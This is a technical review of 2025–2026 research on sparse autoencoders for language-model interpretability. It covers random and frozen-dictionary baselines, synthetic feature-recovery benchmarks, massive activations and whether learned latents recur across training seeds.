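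A latent from layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responds to "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. A description that names the word will predict the latent's activity well, even though the network cannot distinguish the word's meanings. In the randomised models, latents with higher entropy generally had worse descriptions. The trained model also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, which is closer to what people mean by a concept. Averaging over all latents hides these cases. High entropy alone does not indicate a concept, however, because the noise control had the highest entropy.

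#### Why a random network gives readable latents

Part of the explanation may be that text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most passages. Suppose that the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of word-level features and the columns of D are their directions. A random weight matrix W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

An SAE can still recover the word-level features because z is unchanged, even though the directions have changed. Real networks also have non-linear steps, and Heap and colleagues found that a small random network could make its input look sparser. They left open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

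On either account, the latents of an untrained model may describe its activations correctly, but they aren't evidence of anything learned. The study was originally titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and the revised title shifts the criticism from SAEs to the scores. The revision states that it does not claim SAEs capture nothing extra from trained models. It covers one model family, mostly with one SAE design. It also mentions an earlier study of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

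### A test with 3,200 known features

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues removed the learning from the SAE instead, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They began with synthetic data, as Sharkey and colleagues had in 2022, but made the problem much harder. The earlier data had two true features per dimension, while the new data had 32 (3,200 features in 100 dimensions), with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its settings matched the data.

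When every feature was equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, only three true features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The features were recoverable, since the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

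These percentages count a feature that occurs once in 300,000 samples the same as one that occurs once in 16. The shares can instead be weighted by occurrence, using the frequency distribution given in the paper. If the recovered 7–9% were the most common features, they would make up 50–59% of all feature occurrences, and TopK's 43% would make up almost 99%. The three weaker designs still missed a great deal, but they recovered more than 7–9% of the features in a typical activation.

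Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents. TopK did not have the same advantage on a real language model, where the gap between trained and randomised SAEs was no larger for TopK than for other designs.

### Frozen dictionaries on real models

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three kinds in which part of the network stays at or near random values:

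- In the frozen-decoder SAE, each latent writes a fixed random direction. Training adjusts only the encoder and the offsets.
- In the frozen-encoder SAE, each latent reads a fixed random direction. Training can change its threshold and the direction it writes.
- In the soft-frozen SAE, each decoder direction starts out random and can move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more. The encoder trains freely.

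They trained all of them on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: one-latent probe | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: one-latent probe | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
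| Soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

The editing score comes from RAVEL, a test of editing one fact about an entity. For example, the researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

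#### Which control produced the near-ties

Korznikov and colleagues write in their abstract that the controls match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single control achieved all three scores. The interpretability and editing figures come from the soft-frozen SAE, which scored only 0.66 on probing, and the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing.

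The near-tie on reconstruction also depends on the soft-frozen SAE, which explained 0.79 of the variance with the JumpReLU design on Gemma, against 0.85 for full training. The frozen-decoder version explained only about 0.58 and the frozen-encoder version about 0.60. Frozen-encoder latents, which read random directions, were much less interpretable than fully trained ones. About 30% of them scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, while the fully trained latents averaged 0.90.

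#### How much a cosine of 0.8 allows

A cosine of 0.8 sounds like a tight limit, but it leaves plenty of room to learn. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and v a useful direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Training can move the latent to

w = 0.8r + 0.6v

The squared length of w is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine with r is 0.8, so it satisfies the limit, and its cosine with v is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The cosine between the "random" latent and the useful direction can therefore be about 30 times as large as is typical for two random directions.

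Latents can also combine to match v more closely. If four latents start in random, mutually perpendicular directions and each moves towards v in this way, their sum has a cosine of 0.83 with v, because the random parts partly average out.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any given feature, even with 73,728 attempts. A soft-frozen latent will therefore almost never match a chosen feature exactly, but it could still learn the feature partially, which may be enough for a good score.

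They also tried stricter limits, which help separate the two. In the table below, all SAEs use BatchTopK on Gemma and start from uniformly random directions. The last row differs from the frozen decoder in the previous table because that decoder's random directions followed the covariance of real activations and so contained some information about the model.

| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Highest possible cosine with v | Explained variance | One-latent probe | Editing |
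|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Imposing a cosine-similarity limit of 0.95, which lets each vector turn by at most 18 degrees, lowers explained variance by 0.16. Freezing the vectors completely lowers it by another 0.26. Most of the soft-frozen SAE's advantage over a random dictionary in explained variance therefore comes from small learned movements, as does most of its advantage in editing.

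This fits what Korznikov and colleagues call lazy training. In one ordinary run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, when most decoder directions were still close to where they had started, and ended at 0.86. Their evidence supports the claim that an SAE can score well after moving its directions only a little, which is weaker than the claim that random directions score as well as learned ones.

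#### What survives for each score

The strongest result is in sparse probing, where the fully trained SAE on Gemma scores 0.721 and the version with a frozen decoder scores 0.692. Chance is 0.5, so the frozen version achieves 87% of the fully trained SAE's improvement over chance. With so many latents to choose from, some will separate almost any two groups of texts, so a probing score of 0.7 is poor evidence that training found meaningful decoder directions.

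The result is limited because a probe uses only the latents' activations, which depend on the encoder, and the frozen-decoder SAE still has a trained encoder. When the encoder was frozen instead, the score fell to 0.638. The test is also imprecise, and the gap of 0.029 is below Chanin's noise threshold of 0.035 for single runs. A more precise test might find a clear difference. With five latents per probe, the scores were further apart, at 0.849 and 0.797.

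In the editing test, an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, the average of 0 for failing to change the intended fact and 1 for leaving every other fact intact. The fully trained SAE scored only slightly higher on Llama (0.533) and in a later layer of Gemma (0.512), so the controls came close in both cases mainly because every method did poorly. The fully trained SAE scored well above 0.5 only in the layer shown in the tables. In that layer, the SAE with the frozen decoder kept about a quarter of the margin above 0.5, and the soft-frozen SAE kept all of it.

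Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on 30 comparisons per score, across two SAE designs, three model layers and five versions of the controls. Fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. With three seeds per SAE, the tests may have been too weak to detect differences in the remaining comparisons. It is therefore too strong to say that the controls match fully trained SAEs overall.

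The researchers call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three controls on the same data, preferably with several seeds, and report the gap for each score separately. This advice is useful even to readers who doubt the headline result, because a score of 0.72 is easier to interpret when they know that a random decoder gets 0.69.

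### Do the scores track known features?

Chanin's May 2026 audit describes the result much as the original paper's abstract does, saying that random-feature baselines matched trained SAEs on three tests. It does not separate the fully frozen controls from the soft-frozen one. The audit's own findings about the scores are more mixed. On synthetic data, sparse probing ranked SAEs in roughly the right order. For concepts built at least partly from features that the dictionary had room for, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and feature recovery was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents.

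This is compatible with the random controls, because a score can rank dictionaries correctly and still be nearly as high for a poor one as for a good one. With 16 latents per probe, for example, accuracy on the simplest tasks was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although feature recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Two other SAEBench scores failed more plainly. Both measure the effect of deleting the latents most closely tied to a concept. The first measures whether this removes an unwanted correlation from a classifier, and the second whether it damages the classifier for that concept without damaging classifiers for related concepts. When Chanin deleted 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as SAEs trained on more data, so an untrained SAE would be rated above a trained one. On the first score, even with ten latents deleted, a perfect dictionary built from the true features ranked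 below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

#### A larger synthetic benchmark

Chanin's synthetic data came from a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso described in *SynthSAEBench* (February 2026). It has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Unlike the features in Korznikov and colleagues' test, many are correlated, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. The features also overlap less. The cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, whereas it would average roughly 0.37 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions.

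The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because a real model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for its closest true feature and measured its F1 score. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while logistic regression on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The comparison is not quite even, because the regression was trained with labels and the SAE's closest features may not be the same 4,096. But it reproduces, in a setting where the true features are known, the SAE disadvantage that Kantamneni and colleagues had found on real data.

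Reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, these SAEs reconstructed even better and recovered the features less well. They seem to have lowered the error by using accidental overlaps between features. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but recovered the features best.

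Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. TopK had the highest average similarity to the true features (0.644 with k = 20 and 0.825 with k = 100), and Matryoshka had the lowest (0.309 and 0.375). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested TopK, but the two teams' results for Matryoshka conflict. The teams used different settings and measures of recovery, and probably different dictionary sizes, because 4,096 latents could hardly average a similarity of 0.825 over 16,384 features. The benchmark will not show which design recovers features best until someone runs both sets of settings with one measure.

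Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the SAEs are at fault, because no design perfectly recovered the features even though their data satisfy the assumption that features are directions. That conclusion is fair for the benchmark, but it does not show that real models satisfy the assumption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. They present the benchmark as a minimum test that a good SAE design should pass before anyone tries it on a language model.

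### A few very large activations

Explained variance has another weakness on real models. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, often the first in a passage, so a single direction can account for nearly all the variance in a layer. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models and found that this direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layer.

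An SAE that reconstructs this one direction well gets a high score whatever it does elsewhere. Let w be the direction's share of the variance, U₁ the unexplained share along it and U₂ the unexplained share of everything else. The total is

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

If U₁ is close to zero, U₂ is about U/(1 − w). For example, if w = 0.99 and the SAE fails to explain half of the variance outside the dominant direction, U is only 0.005, so the SAE still explains 99.5% of the total variance. In the most extreme real case, Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

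The same direction distorts attempts to find a model's most important latents. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the SAE has to reconstruct (6, 0). It could use one latent with direction (1, 0) and value 6, or two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with value 5, which contribute (3, 4) and (3, −4). Both solutions are exact, so a TopK SAE that allows two active latents has the same reconstruction loss with either.

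Researchers often measure a latent's importance by deleting it and seeing how much worse the model's predictions get. Deleting the second latent of the pair leaves (3, 4). The reconstruction then has a value of 4 in a direction where the true activation was zero, so the damage can be large even if the latent represents nothing in that direction. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important latent that lay outside the dominant direction. This caused 88–100% of the damage done by deleting the whole latent.

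Many different sets of latents can cancel in this way, and each training run produces a different set. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The original sparsity penalty largely avoids the problem because it is larger for the pair, whose activations sum to 10, than for the single latent, whose activation is 6. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%.

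They also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Inserting the SAE also degraded the model's predictions by up to 44% less.

The effect varies with the model and how the data is prepared. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token lowered the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. The two Gemma 2 models were the least affected, so the distortion is unlikely to explain most results from the original Gemma Scope. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the reported total.

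Korznikov and colleagues reported only total explained variance, which does not show how close the soft-frozen SAE comes to a fully trained one outside any dominant direction. Removing that direction also does not make the rest of a dictionary recur across runs, since Delisle and Tan still found a match in a second run for only 44–68% of all latents.

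## Whether repeated training finds the same features, 2025 to 2026

Researchers who name a latent usually mean to name something in the language model. Training a second SAE on the same activations is a test of this that takes little compute. If the second SAE doesn't learn the same latent, that latent depends at least partly on the random initialization. Estimates of the share of latents that reappear range from 30% to 94%, but they come from different SAEs and use different rules for deciding whether two latents are the same.

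### How to pair two dictionaries

The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers must match latents across dictionaries before comparing them. The usual method computes the cosine similarity between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possible one. A simpler method, used for the MMCS in 2022, matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several latents can share a partner.

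Suppose dictionary A has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and dictionary B has (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.28, 0.96). All have length 1, and their cosine similarities are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.96 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 (0.8) and A2 (0.6), and B3 is the nearest neighbour of A3 (0.96). A one-to-one pairing can match B1 with only one latent. If that latent is A1, the best remaining match for A2 is 0.28. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives the highest total, 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.96 = 2.16.

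Many studies count two latents as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7. At that threshold, two of A's latents recur under nearest-neighbour matching but only one under one-to-one pairing. At a threshold of 0.5, all three recur under either method. Some researchers also compare encoder directions, which largely determine when a latent is active. If the encoder directions of A3 and B3 had a similarity of only 0.6, no latent would reach 0.7 on both measures. The same two dictionaries can share all, two thirds, one third or none of their latents, depending on how matches are counted.

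Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, which is far from identical. They are still much more alike than two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, which typically have a similarity of about 0.04.

### Two runs on the same data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder weights were both matched to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

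One-to-one pairing matched most latents with their nearest neighbour, so choosing between the two methods made almost no difference here. The similarities formed a high group and a low group, as Cunningham and Riggs had seen on a tiny model in 2023.

After seven more runs on Pythia, making nine in total, about 35% of latents had no partner in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 58% chance of having no partner in each other run, that figure would be only about 1% (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013), so chance alone does not explain the unmatched latents. On average, each dictionary had more than 11,000 latents that appeared in no other, or roughly 100,000 across all nine, three times the size of one dictionary.

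The most frequently active latents tended to recur in every run, and the rarest tended to recur in none, although some unmatched latents were active more often than some that always recurred. Unmatched latents had lower automated interpretability scores on average, but many scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to short groups of characters inside longer words. A latent with a good description may therefore not recur, and any single run probably misses many latents that people could interpret.

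Agreement between training runs fell with larger dictionaries and with more active latents (higher k), and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose take this as evidence that feature absorption is not the main cause of disagreement, because longer training and fewer active latents make absorption worse, yet both raised agreement. On GPT-2, SAEs with the original sparsity penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity.

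Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. The shared seed may partly explain any resemblance between dictionaries from its neighbouring layers.

### Larger dictionaries split and combine latents

Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough dictionary would return the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Their main test used eight ReLU SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

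Stitching tests whether an SAE is complete by inserting latents from a larger SAE into it. A latent that improves the reconstruction adds something the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there and should replace its counterpart instead. On GPT-2, latents with a decoder similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE mostly improved the reconstruction. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 of these compared with the SAE half its size, and adding them lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%.

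One of the larger SAE's new latents responds to "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no good substitute for it. The smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher on text where this latent was active than on other text, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

Other latents in the larger dictionaries seemed to combine several from the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Describing a blue square takes two active latents if each colour and each shape has its own latent, but only one if each of the nine combinations has its own. As in the earlier example of French legal text, the sparsity penalty favours the combinations once the dictionary is large enough to hold them.

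To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from an average of four of its own 2,304 latents. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given a list of parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

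The parts that the meta-SAE finds in a latent are not necessarily more basic than the latent itself, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions and is itself trained to favor sparse solutions. But its latents resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which is good evidence that large dictionaries often recombine what smaller ones contain. A larger dictionary therefore adds some missing information and also changes how existing information is divided among latents. The number of latents for a concept depends on the dictionary's size, so it cannot be treated as a count of the model's features.

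Leask and colleagues found a match for 94% of latents between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. This is more than twice the 42% on Pythia, but they used ReLU SAEs and compared only decoder directions. Agreement between runs is also not enough to make units canonical, because these highly repeatable dictionaries were still incomplete and many of their latents broke down into parts. Every run may learn a composite latent such as "blue square" if the sparsity penalty favours it.

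### Can training choices raise agreement?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied in *Position* that low agreement is not inevitable and that researchers should routinely report agreement. They measure it as the average similarity of decoder directions under the best one-to-one pairing, with no threshold. TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on a language model's activations. Pairs of dictionaries with higher scores also had more similar descriptions for their matched latents.

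The average similarity can be 0.80 even if fewer than 80% of the latents recurred, since 60% could match perfectly while the other 40% have a similarity of 0.5. In the three-latent example, the average is 0.72 although only one latent in three reaches 0.7. The measure also ignores the sign of the similarity, so it treats opposite directions as a perfect match, even though a latent with non-negative activations can write only one of them.

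Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem from dictionary learning. The theorem requires that no two different combinations of at most k latents produce the same activation, a requirement they call the spark condition. If two dictionaries satisfy it and both reconstruct a suitable set of examples exactly, they are identical except for the order and scaling of their latents.

For n latents, the theorem uses this many examples:

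k × C(n, k)²

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. In the synthetic test, n was 16 and k was 3, so the formula requires 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples. The TopK SAE scored 0.97 against the true features with only 50,000, so the requirement is stricter than necessary in practice. But for 16,384 latents and a k of 64, the formula gives more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. Real SAEs also never reconstruct their inputs exactly. The theorem shows that a unique answer is possible under ideal conditions, but it cannot explain a score of 0.80 on a real model.

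The ReLU SAE scored only 0.63 on the synthetic data. TopK scored higher, the reverse of what Paulo and Belrose found on GPT-2. One difference is that the synthetic test used the correct k and number of latents for the TopK SAE, and nobody knows either value for a language model.

### Different latents in similar spaces

Two dictionaries might also describe the same structure with different latents. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) looked for such shared structure between different language models, such as Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. The coordinates of two models have no common meaning, so directions in one can't be compared directly with directions in the other. Lan and colleagues instead paired the latents whose activations correlated best on the same text, then compared the relations among these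 latents in one model with those in the other.

One of their measures computes the distance between every pair of latents in the first dictionary, does the same for their partners in the second, and correlates the two sets of distances. If one dictionary were an exact rotation of the other, all the distances would match, even though partners could point in completely different directions.

The scores were much higher than for random pairings, especially in the middle layers. But before scoring, Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs with no keyword in common, which raised the scores considerably. Random pairing is also an easy baseline to beat. The result supports the claim that latents for related concepts are arranged similarly in different models, but only for latents that already had a recognisable match in the other model.

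### Which latents fail to recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, gave the most detailed account of the latents that do not recur across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data, 16,384 latents and k = 64 each time. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%.

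About 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable and 38% were in between. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. That is well above the 42% on Pythia, but this matching rule ignores the encoder, and the model, layer type and dictionary size also differ.

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
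| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

These results match Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU SAEs are more repeatable but reconstruct less accurately. However, a JumpReLU SAE that explained as much variance as the TopK SAE with k = 80 had a third as many unstable latents, although it used more active latents per token. Longer training also reduced the share of unstable latents, but in the main TopK setting that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

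Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing random sets of stable latents did much more harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The average unstable latent was active on 0.18% of tokens and the average stable one on 0.44%, so the larger unstable sets were still active more often in total. The comparison leaves out the 38% of latents between the two groups, so it does not show that everything outside the stable half is unimportant.

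The descriptions of stable and unstable latents also differed. "Substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

#### A shared region with no fixed axes

Unstable latents from different runs occupied the same region of activation space, although individual ones almost never recurred. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents accounted for those of another run nearly as well as for the first run's own. A classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder directions in one run worked about as well on another.

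To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found the plane. Many pairs of directions can produce the same point in a plane, so training for reconstruction does little to move latents toward the true ones.

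This explains instability in the synthetic data, but the evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. By their measure, GPT-2's unstable latents filled 59–65% of the available dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A random subspace of 480 dimensions would capture about 62% of the squared length of an average direction, so two subspaces this large will overlap considerably whatever they represent. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

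They also showed that agreement between runs measures something that automated interpretability scores do not. When they repeated the autoencoder training on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, although the feature descriptions could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found with Pythia.

Finally, they pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most repeatable ones as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as a standard SAE and did about as well on SAEBench. Stability therefore doesn't have to make reconstruction worse, but this method requires several training runs to produce one dictionary.

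### More data, and what it does to the latents

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained four SAE designs on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million activations, and compared each with the same design trained on 500 million. Most scores with less data were close to those with 500 million activations. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered was 0.007 lower with 5 million activations and 0.002 lower with 25 million. Sparse-probe accuracy did not differ significantly, and some SAEs trained on less data had less feature absorption.

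The individual latents took much longer to approach the reference latents. The table uses Paulo and Belrose's strict rule and a weaker one, which requires only that a latent have the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings.

| SAE on Gemma-2-2B | Activations | Same partner | Shared at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
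| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The threshold has a large effect on the proportion of shared features. For a BatchTopK SAE on Pythia-160M with 50 million activations, the proportion was 62% at a threshold of 0.3, 38% at 0.5 and 15% at 0.7.

The high "same partner" figures may partly reflect a common starting point. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (2,782, for example). With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely if the runs had started from independent random values. One of those pairs had an average similarity below 0.2 and two different descriptions, so its latents may have had little in common except their starting values. If the runs did share a seed, the strict figures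 could also be higher than they would be with independent seeds.

It is also unclear how much of the change comes from the amount of data and how much from the length of training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once. These statements can hardly both be true, because with batches of 2,048, using each activation once gives about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and 244,000 for 500 million. The natural ceiling for the 29% is the agreement between two SAEs trained on all 500 million activations, not 100%, since even long runs from different seeds disagree.

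#### The conditions for recovery

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually learn the same latents as one trained on all of it, as the total amount of data grows. The proof has four conditions:

- Both runs have the same design, preprocessing and objective.
- With enough data, the average loss on each sample approaches the true average for every setting of the weights.
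- Training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss.
- Every solution with the lowest loss has the same latents, apart from their order.

Researchers can ensure that the first condition holds, and random sampling makes the second reasonable. The fourth, identifiability, is the most doubtful for real models. With 20 features in a plane, for example, many dictionaries can fit almost equally well. The third is also doubtful, because the loss has many local minima, which Paulo and Belrose blame for the differences between seeds. Runs on identical data still disagreed after 10 billion tokens, which suggests that at least one of these two conditions fails in practice, a problem that more data alone would not fix.

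### Does removing a matched latent do the same thing?

Two latents can write the same direction but activate on different inputs, so ablating (deleting) one may not have the same effect as ablating the other. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors.

For each of three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five ReLU SAEs from different seeds. He removed a latent, separately removed its partner from another run, and compared the two changes in the model's output:

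ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change from removing the original latent, δ′ is the change from removing its partner, and the sums run over images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. If the partner has exactly half the effect in the same direction, ε is 0.25, so the pair just passes.

| Setting | Active latents per token | Both similarities above 0.7 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 20% of pairs | 12% |
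| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 76 | 79% | 70% |

Every pair that passed had both similarities above 0.7, but so did many that failed, including 208 of 512 in the first setting. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners or when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, a control that had scored nearly as well as a trained SAE on some benchmarks.

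A cheaper test compares what the two latents add at the layer itself:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

In this formula, c is the similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of the latents' activations across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If c = 0.95, ρ = 0.75 and r = 1, the layer error is 2 − 1.425 = 0.575, so the pair fails a limit of 0.25 even though the directions are almost the same. This rule was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

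Li also tried replacing a missing partner with several latents from the other dictionary. If a latent had split into pieces, the pieces together should reproduce its effect. Combining up to eight latents barely changed the number of passes. Even a weighted sum of all the latents rescued at most 11 of the hundreds of weak matches in each setting. This is evidence against simple splitting as the main reason matches failed, at least in these SAEs. The SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, and some were far from sparse, with up to 552 latents active at once, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

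### What a recurring group can support

Claims about a group of latents can still hold if the group recurs across training runs but its members do not. A researcher could say that GPT-2 uses a particular region of its activation space for word fragments and punctuation, and expect another run to find that region. Scores for the whole dictionary can also stay almost the same when the latents change. A hypothesis that someone found with a latent and then confirmed on new data still holds if the latent does not recur, because the confirmation does not depend on it.

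Claims about individual units are harder to defend. A diagram that traces a computation through named latents may describe how one training run divided up the region. The absence of a latent is also weak evidence that the model lacks the feature, because another seed might have produced that latent. This undermines the hope, which Paulo and Belrose quote from earlier work, of listing all of a model's features to check that it will never lie. Steering with a single latent is less affected, since the edit changes the model whatever the latent represents. But anyone who retrains the SAE has to find and test a suitable latent again.

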